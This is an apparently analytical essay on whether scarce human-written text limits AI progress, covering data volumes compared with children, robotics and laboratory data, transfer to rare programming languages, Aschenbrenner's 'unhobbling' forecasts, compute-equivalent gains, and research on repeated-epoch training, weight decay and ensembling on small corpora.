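| Learner | Words | Multiple of a child's 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Child by age 13 | up to 100 million | 1 |
| Person of college age | 350 million | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 | 6.4 billion | 64 |
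| Pythia | 240 billion | 2,400 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 26 trillion | 260,000 |

A common estimate is that children hear 30,000 words a day. At that rate, a child would need about 2.4 million years to hear as many words as DeepSeek's model was trained on. The BabyLM organisers describe the usual gap between children and language models as a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which recent models exceed by a wide margin.

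These ratios exaggerate the difference in learning ability. Children see and touch the things people talk about, and they get replies when they speak. The model also learns far more than a child, including many programming languages and the contents of millions of articles. Overtraining adds tokens it didn't need.

Comparing models with children is fairer when the models are trained on only as much language as a child hears. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) notes that such models fall short of children's command of language. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of videos recorded around individual children between 6 and 36 months old. As the data grew, the models improved acceptably in grammar, but in word meaning and knowledge of the world they improved less than models trained on synthetic text. This may be partly because the transcripts leave out what the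 children could see. If so, even a complete record of the words in a setting may lack the information that makes those words easy to learn from.

Children may also get better at learning as they go. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) compared children's vocabularies with those of small models trained on samples of 24 million words, including speech addressed to children, and found accelerating returns only in the children. If larger models also lack them, adding more data won't by itself make each new skill easier to teach. But 24 million words is about a millionth of DeepSeek's corpus, so the result may not hold for larger models.

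### Robotics and laboratory science

Developers could start by training language models on text that people had already written, but they have no comparable stock of data for robots. A video of someone folding a shirt shows the movement, but not how hard the fingers press or which motor commands would make a robot do the same.

Suppose a robot's recordings yield 30 tokens per second, the rate Epoch AI assumed for video. Matching DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would then take one robot roughly 35,000 years of continuous operation, or ten thousand robots three and a half years. A robot might need far less data than a language model, or it might need more if much of the footage showed the same few movements. Either way, physical data accumulates in real time, so collecting it faster means buying more machines or hiring more people to operate them.

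Simulation avoids this limit because a computer can run many virtual robots at once, and faster than real ones. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever agreed that robots can become dexterous after a huge amount of simulated training. But he said it seemed "very out of reach" to teach a robot in the real world to pick up a new skill as quickly as a person does. Simulation works best for tasks whose physics a computer can reproduce accurately. Cloth, liquids and crowded kitchens are harder to simulate than a rigid block on a table.

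Laboratory science has produced a great deal of text, but it describes results. In *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, von Werra calls papers the end product of a process that also includes designing experiments, investigating failures and arguing with colleagues. A paper might report that a reaction works at a certain temperature but omit the twenty failed attempts, which would help someone plan the next experiment.

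Von Werra argues that synthetic data can't easily replace the missing laboratory data, because a computer can check a proof but someone usually has to run an experiment to check a scientific claim. A model can attempt a programming problem thousands of times in a day, while an experiment on living cells may take days to give one answer. He gives no figure for how much data is missing, but thinks laboratories could narrow the gap by keeping structured logs of their experiments and using software that records the work as it happens. Laboratories therefore already produce much of the necessary information, even if they don't keep it, whereas robotics has to generate most of its data from scratch.

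### Transfer to unfamiliar tasks

The main reply is that a model doesn't need examples of every task. Broad pretraining gives it general skills, and it can learn the rest from instructions and examples in its context, the text available to it when it answers. This ability drew wide attention with GPT-3, which could learn somewhat new tasks from a handful of examples. So a model that understands accounting and can program might build a good spreadsheet without having trained on examples of analysts doing so.

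*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested this with programming languages that hardly anyone uses. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. GitHub labels about 685,000 repositories as Python but only 2,028 as Brainfuck and 125 as Whitespace. The same 80 problems can be solved in any of these languages, and the best of five models solved all of them in Python. No model solved more than 11.2 percent in any of the five rare languages, even with the documentation in the prompt and several rounds of error messages, and none solved any in Whitespace.

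Adding three solved problems to the prompt raised the average score by only 0.8 points. Sharma and Chopra contrast this with earlier work by Wang and colleagues, in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7 to 30.8 percent on Pyth, a language derived from Python. Models seem to learn from examples more easily when the new task resembles one they already know.

The test is weaker evidence for the argument about sparse examples than the scores suggest, because the inventors of these languages made them difficult on purpose. A language with only eight commands could still be hard to write in even if millions of programs had been published in it. A follow-up study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), gives a stronger reason for doubt. In it, models had a workspace where they could save files and run programs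 any number of times. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had solved no Whitespace problems in the first study, now solved all 80. It averaged 99.7 percent over four rare languages, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9 percent.

The models succeeded on the hardest languages by working through Python. For Brainfuck, they wrote Python programs to generate the code, ran that code and corrected the Python when it failed. When the researchers banned this method, the number of Brainfuck problems solved fell below 30 for both GPT-5.4, from 79, and Opus 4.6, from 64. The ban barely affected results in Whitespace, so tools and repeated testing were enough there. GPT-5.4 overcame the lack of examples without further training, so it was not an absolute barrier.

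Not every model could do this. Six models that scored within 6.6 points of one another on a standard test of software repair differed by as much as 88 points on the rare languages, where the weakest averaged 11.3 percent. Written advice on how to use the Python method barely helped three weaker models. With a small library of working helper code, derived from Opus 4.6's attempts but containing no solutions to the test problems, one of them solved 64 Brainfuck problems instead of 12. For these models, reusable pieces of skilled work helped much more than a description of how to do it, although the library left the weakest of the three near its original score.

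Strong models can therefore reach beyond their training examples if they can translate a new task into a familiar one and easily test the result. Parts of the analyst's job meet those conditions. A model can write Python that builds the spreadsheet and checks whether the totals agree. But no program can check whether the assumed growth rate is sensible, and the company's actual growth may not be known for years. To judge the rate, the model still depends on examples of skilled analysts weighing assumptions against each other, or on feedback from people who can do so.

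## The view that unhobbling and post-training will sustain progress

GPT-5.4 mastered rare programming languages once it had a workspace, without further training. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, called such gains "unhobbling" in *Situational Awareness*. He thought that pretraining gives a model much more ability than it can use at first. Developers can release that ability by removing obvious handicaps, such as having to answer a hard mathematics problem without room to work through it. Most of these changes need little human-written text, so they could keep models improving while new text is scarce.

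### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He starts with the compute used in the largest training runs, which had grown by about half an order of magnitude, or 3.2 times, a year. He then adds algorithmic efficiency, since better methods let a developer reach the same performance with less compute, and estimates this gain at another half an order of magnitude a year. Ten times the compute, used ten times as efficiently, counts as 100 times the "effective compute".

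| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4, 2019 to 2023 | Forecast for 2023 to 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |
| Unhobbling | from raw model to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He argues that a second jump of the same size by the end of 2027 would plausibly produce models that can do the work of an AI researcher.

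His best guess of five orders of magnitude is higher than his own trends imply. If compute and efficiency each grow by half an order of magnitude a year, together they add four orders of magnitude in four years. Reaching five would require compute to grow a thousandfold instead of a hundredfold, which would take a training cluster costing $100 billion or more. He calls the thousandfold increase plausible and the hundredfold increase very likely.

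The gains from unhobbling are additional to these figures. He considers them the hardest to quantify and gives no yearly rate, but judges them to be at least roughly as large as the gains from compute or from efficiency. He expected that by 2027 unhobbling would turn chatbots into something like remote colleagues, able to work alone on a project for weeks.

### His answer to the shortage of text

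Aschenbrenner took the shortage seriously. Common Crawl held more than 100 trillion tokens, but simple deduplication left 30 trillion, only about twice what Llama 3 had used. Public code came to a few trillion tokens at most. He also cited research that found almost no further gains from training on the same text after 16 passes. Without something new, he wrote, progress would plateau despite the huge investments.

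He thought models could get around the data shortage by learning far more from the text they have. He didn't expect unhobbling to solve it. He compared pretraining to skimming a dense mathematics textbook. A student instead reads a few pages, discusses them with friends, tries some problems, fails, and tries again until the material makes sense. Synthetic data and reinforcement learning are attempts to let models learn in a similar way. His precedent was AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. It first imitated expert games, then surpassed those experts by playing millions of games against itself.

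Aschenbrenner also pointed to optimism among people inside the laboratories, such as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed that data would not block progress. A reader's commentary, *Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1*, calls insider optimism a very weak argument but finds the argument about studying a text more deeply much stronger. That seems right, since laboratory heads have an interest in sounding confident. But the comparison with Go also has a gap, because most work has no equivalent of the rules that settle who won a game. Aschenbrenner himself saw "a very real chance things stall out" if nobody found an equivalent of self-play for language models.

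### The kinds of unhobbling

**Instruction tuning and human feedback.** A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow requests by showing it about 13,000 demonstrations. It then trained a second model to predict which of several answers people would prefer, and used that model's ratings as the reward in reinforcement learning. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that all this took about 0.3 percent as much computing as pretraining. People preferred the answers of a small model with this training to those of a model more than 100 times larger without it. However, the training mainly made existing abilities easier to use, and InstructGPT did little or no better than before on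 many standard language tests.

A model that reasons step by step can build on intermediate results, because each step it writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one. Researchers first got models to do this by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, and developers now train models to do it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) suggests that such training improves how a model supplies context for its own later computation, and that it draws on capabilities the model already has after supervised fine-tuning. Written steps can preserve mistakes as well as correct results, so part of the skill is checking them.

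Some of a model's handicaps come from a lack of tools. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to call a calculator, a search engine and a few other programs. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. It also had a translation program, but its translations hardly improved. Tools don't fit the idea of latent ability very well, because a search engine supplies facts that the model may never have learned. This helps a developer who is short of data. OpenAI used only about 6,200 human demonstrations to teach a version of GPT-3 to use a web browser, which gave it access to text it hadn't memorised.

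**Scaffolding** is a program that organises the work around a model. It might prompt one copy of the model for a plan, several others for solutions, and another for criticism. Davidson and colleagues describe a scaffold called LATS, in which a model writes code, tests it, reviews its failures and searches through alternatives. GPT-3.5 with LATS used about 80 times its normal computing and beat a plainly prompted GPT-4 on a programming test. SWE-bench is a test made from real software repairs. Aschenbrenner reports that GPT-4 solved about 2 percent of its tasks alone and 14 to 23 percent inside an agent called Devin.

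**Longer context.** GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens, GPT-4 up to 32,000 at its release, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro more than a million. A model with a context this long can read a company's documents before starting work, as a new employee would. Gemini also learned to translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, from a grammar book and a dictionary in its context. It did about as well as a person given the same materials. A good manual in the context can therefore make up for a gap in the training data.

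Aschenbrenner estimates that models in 2024 could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens, which he equates with a few minutes of human thought at 100 tokens a minute. Hundreds of thousands of tokens would correspond to a working week, and millions to months. To estimate how much longer thinking at the time of use would help, he borrows a result from the board game Hex, in which about 16 times more computing during play could replace ten times more in training. If language models behaved the same way, 10,000 times more thinking would be worth roughly 1,000 times more pretraining.

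DeepMind's AlphaCode, which writes programs, also shows that computation used in answering can substitute for training compute. Davidson and colleagues calculate that generating a million candidate programs instead of a thousand improved results as much as increasing training compute more than 100-fold. But AlphaCode could discard programs that failed the example tests, and a Hex program can check who has won. Extra computation helps less when a model can't distinguish good ideas from bad ones, and it makes every answer more expensive.

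Developers have since removed some of the handicaps he listed in 2024. He complained that models mostly didn't think before answering and had very limited tools. Olmo 3 Think does not have the first handicap, and K2-Horizon does not have the second. He was right that these improvements were within reach, but it is harder to establish how much pretraining they are worth.

### Compute-equivalent gain

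An extra ten points on a mathematics test and an extra ten on a trivia quiz aren't the same amount of progress. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert each improvement into the pretraining compute that would have achieved the same result:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train the original model, and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that performs as well as the improved one without the improvement. A gain of 5 means that the change raises performance on that test as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining compute would. The paper applies the measure to what it calls post-training enhancements, which include methods that involve no training, such as prompts and scaffolds.

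Their estimate for step-by-step reasoning compares two sizes of Google's PaLM. On two sets of arithmetic word problems, reasoning in steps improved the 62-billion-parameter model more than increasing its size to 540 billion parameters did. Both models were trained on 780 billion tokens, so the larger one used about nine times the compute. The estimated gain from step-by-step reasoning is therefore equivalent to about a ninefold increase in training compute.

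The second case is a verifier, a model trained to judge whether a solution is correct. A GPT-3 model with about 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one its verifier rated highest. It outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that was fine-tuned on the same problems and had taken 26 times as much compute to train. The verifier therefore helped more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have. Training the verifier took very little compute, but each answer took 200 times the smaller model's usual amount, which is nearly eight times what the larger model would have used.

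| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | 1 (translation) to over 20 (facts, arithmetic) | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Step-by-step reasoning | about 9 on several tests | none | up to 10 times |
| LATS scaffold | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
| Verifier | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| InstructGPT | 1 (many language tests) to over 3,900 (following instructions) | 0.3% | unchanged |

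Most of the techniques in the survey have gains above 5, and many above 20. But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they warn against trusting any single figure. Papers tend to report the tests on which a method looks best. The measure also stops making sense where extra pretraining barely helps. One of their extrapolations, for a model called Minerva on competition mathematics, gave a gain of 1.2 million.

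Poorly trained comparison models inflate the figures too. The larger PaLM was trained on only 1.4 tokens per parameter, far below the 20 that are optimal under the 2022 scaling law. By that law, a developer who enlarged the smaller PaLM and its corpus together could have matched the larger one's loss with three to five times the smaller model's compute, depending on which estimates of the law's constants are used. If test scores follow loss, the demonstrated gain from step-by-step reasoning falls from ninefold to between threefold and fivefold. Davidson and colleagues also found smaller gains with newer models.

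The survey dates from 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* updated the measurement in August 2025. It estimated that GPT-4o would have needed on the order of ten times more pretraining to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on one science test and two mathematics tests. That equals two years of growth at half an order of magnitude a year. Written reasoning helps a great deal in these subjects, so the figure probably overstates the gain for work in general.

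### One year later

An independent audit in mid-2025 compared the essay's forecasts with public data and concluded that they had roughly held. Its evidence was firmest for investment, chip production and electricity, which had all kept up with the forecasts. Revenue and the size of the largest single training clusters had fallen behind.

The audit projected that the compute used to train leading models would grow by half an order of magnitude a year, from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 operations to about 3 × 10^26 by mid-2025. xAI's Grok 3 used about two and a half times the compute projected for its date. Claude Opus 4 was about 40 percent below the projection, according to a speculative estimate, and Meta's largest Llama 4 model used about a sixth of the projected amount. The audit found no usable estimates for OpenAI's reasoning models or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

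The audit's figure for algorithmic efficiency contains a mistake. The audit multiplied rough estimates of the gains from better optimisers, architectures and data to get an improvement of 3.5 to 10 times since GPT-4, then spread this over 15 months, which gives 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. But GPT-4 was released in March 2023, 27 months before the audit's cutoff in June 2025. The corrected range is about 0.24 to 0.44 orders of magnitude a year, somewhat below the forecast.

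Other estimates support him better. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three: a halving of the required compute every eight months, a gain of about three times a year, and Amodei's guess of about four times a year. The forecast was 3.2 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets a far higher number by tracking the least training compute any model used to reach a given test score. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.) Test scores of finished models reflect post-training as well as pretraining, which may explain part of the difference. Adding unhobbling to an efficiency estimate based on test scores therefore counts some of the same gains twice.

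The audit's weakest estimate is for unhobbling, at 0.56 orders of magnitude a year, with a range of 0.2 to 0.9. The audit combined typical improvements in test results of two to five times from new training methods and one to three times from tools and scaffolds. For example, reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, which the audit counted as a gain of 4.5 times.

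But a ratio of scores isn't a ratio of compute. If ten times the pretraining would have added 30 points on that competition, the 55-point improvement is worth about 70 times the compute. If it would have added only 10 points, the improvement is worth about 350,000 times. The audit also describes its method as unrigorous. Its agreement with a rate of half an order of magnitude a year is therefore no evidence for that rate. The tenfold gain that Epoch AI measured for o1 is better support for large gains from unhobbling, though it covers only one step and three tests.

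### Substitutes or complements

Unhobbling might not be able to replace pretraining, even if it has contributed as much to progress so far. The objection is that pretraining gives a model latent ability, and unhobbling raises the share of it that the model can use. If that share rises from 30 to 60 percent, usable ability doubles. Once it reaches 90 percent, even perfect unhobbling can increase usable ability by only another ninth. Part of the gain from each technique also comes only once. A developer can keep improving a model's step-by-step reasoning, but can't introduce it a second time. On this view, only more pretraining can add latent ability, and that requires more text, which is in short supply.

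Aschenbrenner's description of unhobbling as unlocking "latent capabilities" leaves him open to this objection. He also expected that the remote colleague would probably need a somewhat better base model than GPT-4, though possibly not a much better one.

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each is worth more when there is more of the other. Adding up orders of magnitude treats pretraining and unhobbling as substitutes, so a tenfold gain from unhobbling makes up for a tenfold shortfall in pretraining, whatever the size of the model. If they are complements, the gain from unhobbling depends on the base model, and the sum overestimates future progress when pretraining slows.

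There is good evidence that unhobbling and pre-training are complements to some degree. Davidson and colleagues note that step-by-step prompting usually helps larger models more, that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools, and that small models barely benefited from solved examples in the prompt. The weaker models in the tests on rare programming languages also gained little from written advice.

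Even if larger models benefit more from unhobbling, today's models could still have large gains left. Aschenbrenner reports GPT-4's results on tests of independent work run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. With the same pretraining throughout, GPT-4 solved 5 percent of the tasks as a raw model, 20 percent with the post-training it had at release, and nearly 40 percent by mid-2024 with better post-training, tools and scaffolding. Nobody knew in advance that this improvement was possible, and no one has a method for measuring how much more a model could improve without further pretraining. Davidson and colleagues list whether these gains have a ceiling as an open question, and suspect that when techniques aimed at the same task are combined, each added technique helps less.

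OpenAI has substituted post-training for a larger training run in at least one generation. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because the company focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model, according to a September 2025 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The same analysis forecast that GPT-6 would need more compute again. A developer may favor post-training for a while because it is newer and cheaper, then return to larger runs once the easy gains are gone, so one such switch doesn't establish whether post-training can sustain progress.

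### New data from a model's own attempts

Proponents reply to this objection that post-training now does more than draw out what a model learned in pretraining. Reinforcement learning produces data on which attempts at a task work, and that data may not be in the original corpus.

Davidson and colleagues review an early example from 2022, in which Haluptzok and colleagues had a language model write programming puzzles and propose solutions. A computer ran the solutions, and the model then trained on those that worked. Training on a million such puzzles took about 0.04 percent of the original training compute. The smallest model tested, with 125 million parameters, improved more than it would have if it had been made 22 times larger.

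Another of their experiments measured how much the checking contributed. A small model initially solved 7.5 percent of the test puzzles. After training on a larger model's unchecked solutions, it solved 21.5 percent, and after training only on solutions that had passed the check, it solved 38.2 percent. The check more than doubled the improvement. A model can't work out which solutions pass from its existing knowledge alone, because that information comes from running the programs.

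Models can also produce training data by criticising one another. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) trained small models on debates between models. Better reasoning accounted for 69 to 100 percent of the improvement, and the rest came from finishing answers within the length limit.

A developer that has such data can also use it outside post-training. Smaller models have learned to reason by training on R1's solutions, and Zyphra already uses written-out reasoning in pretraining. If the solutions that one model discovers become pretraining text for the next, post-training adds to the abilities that models gain in pretraining, which it was expected to exhaust.

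A weak base model still limits this process. If a model solves a task once in 100 attempts on average, 100 attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one correct solution to learn from. If it succeeds once in 100,000, the chance is 0.1 percent, and nearly all the computing produces nothing to learn from. Better pretraining raises the success rate and so makes reinforcement learning more productive, so the two again act as complements. Developers can partly get around this limit by starting with easier tasks and working up, if someone can supply those tasks and check the answers.

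Researchers disagree about how often this training gives models abilities the base model lacked. *Beyond Compression* (2026) found that in mathematics, post-training mostly reduced the number of attempts a model needed to solve easy problems, but on hard problems it could enable the model to find solutions that the base model had not found.

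## How far a fixed stock of text can be stretched

Post-training starts from a pretrained model, so it still matters how much a developer can get out of a limited corpus. Without any new writing, a developer can train on the same text several times or choose the text more carefully. If human text is running out, the gains from both methods should soon fade. If skilled and varied examples are what's scarce, repeating a corpus can teach a model its contents more thoroughly but can't supply skills that the corpus lacks. Aschenbrenner's comparison with a student working through a textbook implies that models have learned only part of what their text could teach them. If repeated and filtered text is nearly as good as new text, developers will reach the limit on quantity years later.

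### What a repeated token is worth

Researchers call one complete run through a training corpus an epoch. The best-known formula for the value of further epochs comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025), who first circulated their work in 2023. They trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, repeating the text to different degrees. Their formula converts a repeated corpus into the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

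D′ = U + U R* (1 − exp(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, meaning the tokens in one pass through the corpus. R is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15.4. Early repeats add almost as much as fresh text, and later ones add less and less.

| Epochs | Corpus counts as | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 times its size | 0.97 |
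| 4 | 3.7 times | 0.91 |
| 16 | 10.6 times | 0.64 |
| 40 | 15.2 times | 0.36 |
| No limit | 16.4 times | approaches 0 |

By this formula, five or six epochs are enough to get the value of a corpus five times as large, which is the upper limit on gains from repetition in the Epoch AI forecast.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value more directly. They compared each model trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained only on fresh text, to find how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one, which agrees with the older formula. After that, the value fell much faster than the formula predicts. The average repeated token was worth half a fresh one after about five epochs in models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten in models trained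 on 300. The formula puts that point at about 25 epochs.

If each repeated pass is worth half as much as new text, five epochs make a corpus count as three times its size, and ten epochs as five and a half times. The fivefold allowance therefore looks reasonable for heavily overtrained models and too high for models near the 20-to-1 ratio. But Chai and Xiong's models in this experiment had at most 361 million parameters, far fewer than the largest in the older study.

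### Why heavy repetition does harm

A model with enough parameters can reduce its loss on the training text by memorising particular passages, including typing errors and chance combinations of words that will never recur. This doesn't help it predict new text and can make its predictions worse. As the model overfits in this way, its loss on the training text keeps falling, while its loss on unseen text reaches a minimum and then rises. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, found that the minimum came after 9 to 14 epochs on corpora of 10 to 100 million tokens.

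The formula for D′ can't describe such a rise, because every repeat increases D′. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) says that Muennighoff and colleagues knew of the problem and excluded most of the overfitted runs when fitting their curve.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, corrected this by adding a penalty to the 2022 scaling law. They trained hundreds of models, from 15 million to a billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens. The simplest version of their formula is

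L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + P × R × N/U

D is now the total number of tokens the model sees, including repeats, so repetition still reduces the error from limited data. But repetition also adds a penalty, the last term, in which P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token, so doubling the model's size on the same corpus doubles the penalty. A more detailed version of the formula fits better, and in it each extra epoch adds a larger penalty than the one before.

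For 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute, the older formula favours 950 million parameters and seven epochs, while the newer one favours 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one's loss was about 0.09 lower. This contradicts the advice of Muennighoff and colleagues to spend extra compute on more epochs for a smaller model.

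Chai and Xiong explain why studies disagree about whether large models tolerate less repetition. In their experiments, the harm from repetition depends on the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. With the corpus fixed, a larger model has fewer unique tokens per parameter, so it overfits sooner. The best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. When the corpus grew with the model, the best number hardly changed.

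Their measurements also allow a rough estimate of how repetition would affect a very large model. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, four epochs would raise the loss by about 0.0075 per token compared with fresh text, assuming four bytes per token. That is about an eighth of the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, so a developer could accept it. But the 15-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example of a frozen corpus has only one unique token per parameter. Four epochs would raise its loss by about 0.18 compared with the same number of fresh tokens, which would lower the loss by only about 0.03 compared with a single epoch. Repetition would therefore leave that model worse off than a single epoch would. These estimates extrapolate a formula from small models to one tens of thousands of times larger, so only the contrast between the two cases deserves much confidence.

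The order of the repeats also matters. In Chai and Xiong's tests, repeating each part of the corpus several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spreading the same repeats over the whole run. Sensible repetition raises the loss far less than that, so a developer has to keep copies of a passage well apart.

### Stronger regularisation

Regularisation is any change to training that discourages memorising. The usual form is weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly towards zero at every training step. A parameter then stays large only if training on many passages keeps it large, so the model tends to lose details that appear in only one passage.

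Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, which suits training on plentiful text. Kim and colleagues tested training with scarce text and ample compute, using 200 million tokens of web text. At the standard setting, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of epochs for each. The best setting for the larger models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, and with it the loss fell steadily as the models grew. Lovelace and colleagues later confirmed the benefit, finding that a tenfold increase in weight decay reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70 percent.

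Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, found, however, that the best weight decay rises with model size and the number of epochs, and falls as the corpus grows. Earlier recipes that ignored this, including Lovelace and colleagues', stopped improving at a modest amount of compute and then got worse. On 100 million tokens, the older recipe's loss never went below 3.35.

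Another way to discourage memorising is to hide some of the input. Xu and colleagues trained each model on the original text and on copies with random tokens missing. When added to strong weight decay, this had about the same effect as having 1.3 times as much unique text, but it required extra training compute.

The same study weakens other researchers' finding that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens rather than predict the next one, learn more from scarce text than ordinary models do. With the standard weight decay, Xu and colleagues also found that diffusion did better, with a loss of 3.60 against 3.88 for ordinary models. With strong weight decay, the loss was 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for ordinary models. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from poor settings in the ordinary models.

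### Averaging several models

Even well-regularised models make errors that depend on chance, such as their random starting values and the order in which they saw the text. Ensembling reduces these errors. A developer trains several models separately on the same corpus and averages their predictions. Yang and colleagues describe the effect with a formula for an ensemble of K models:

ensemble error = shared error + (single-model error − shared error)/K

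Averaging four models removes three quarters of the error that varies from one model to the next. Adding more models never removes the error they share, which includes whatever they all learned wrongly from the same limited text, so ensembling can't replace new data indefinitely. The formula for this comes from a simplified kind of model, but the language-model experiments agree with its main prediction. Averaging reduced the damage from late epochs, and four averaged models had a loss 0.16 lower than a single model twice as wide that used the same compute.

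Kim and colleagues estimated how much text each method saves by calculating how much more text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Best loss | Data saving, extrapolated | Data saving, models actually trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, tuned | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, one model | 3.43 | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
| Strong weight decay and ensembling | 3.17 | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

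The team calculated the often-quoted factor of 5.17 as a limit for infinitely many models of infinite size. The best losses in the last two rows are also such limits. The best ensemble the team trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, saved a factor of 3.75. These savings come on top of those from repetition, since the standard recipe already repeats the text as often as is useful.

An ensemble takes a lot of computation to use, because every model in it has to process every request. Kim and colleagues avoided most of that computation through distillation. They had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a single model on a mixture of that text and the original corpus. The new model was an eighth of the ensemble's total size and kept 83 percent of its improvement.

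The paper's most practical test was in midtraining, where a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was trained further on mathematical text. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 percent for a single model trained on the full 73 billion. The paper describes this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency.

That comparison gives the new methods an advantage. The model trained on 73 billion tokens used the settings of an earlier paper, while the ensemble used smaller batches (a batch is the text a model processes between updates). With 4 billion tokens, smaller batches alone raised the average from 30.6 to 34.5 percent. Repeating the text added 1.3 points, and averaging eight models added 4.8. Better settings might have helped the larger run too, so part of the 17.5-fold gain is probably unrelated to scarce data.

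Later work reduces the amount of training an ensemble needs. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) saved many versions of a model during a few training runs instead of training each from scratch. Each version also learned from the previous one's predictions, and the researchers used a small set of unused text to set each version's weight in the average. On 100 million tokens, this method needed about 56 epochs in total to match an ordinary ensemble that had used 256.

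Mandal and colleagues report a 12.9-fold data saving, measured against the baseline of a public competition. The ordinary ensemble already achieved about a 10-fold saving, and the new method achieved a 12-fold saving with the same number of epochs. Reaching 12.9-fold took 960 epochs. These figures aren't comparable with the 5.17-fold saving reported by Kim and colleagues, who used a stronger baseline.

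Baron and colleagues combined ensembling with weight decay adjusted for each run. Their loss on 100 million tokens fell from 3.27 with 10^19 operations to below 3.20 with ten times as many. Under the earlier recipe, more compute had stopped helping.

### From millions of tokens to trillions

All these experiments used tiny corpora by the standards of current models.

| Study | Unique tokens | Largest model, in parameters |
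|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million to 1.6 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 50 million to 6 billion | 2.2 billion |
| Xu and colleagues | 100 to 400 million | 1.4 billion |
| Mandal and colleagues | 100 million | 1.8 billion |
| Baron and colleagues | 25 to 400 million | 398 million |

DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion training tokens are 330,000 times the 100 million that Mandal and colleagues used, and about 20,000 times the number in Kim and colleagues' largest corpus. Plain repetition has been tested on larger corpora. Judging by Chai and Xiong's settings, the largest corpus they repeated held about 54 billion tokens, but DeepSeek's is still about 600 times larger.

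Some evidence suggests the savings will persist. Kim and colleagues repeated their tests with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and ensembling with strong weight decay saved a factor of about five each time. Their fitted curves predict the same factor for larger corpora. But the team calls these curves noisy, and each is fitted to four points that cover only an eightfold range of corpus sizes.

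Compute is a more serious obstacle. The 20-to-1 rule would pair 200 million tokens with a model of 10 million parameters, which would take about 10^16 operations to train. Based on the paper's settings, the best ensemble took around 10,000 times as much compute. Each model in it had seven parameters for every unique token. At that ratio, 100 trillion tokens of usable text would require models of 700 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion in the largest version of DeepSeek-V4.

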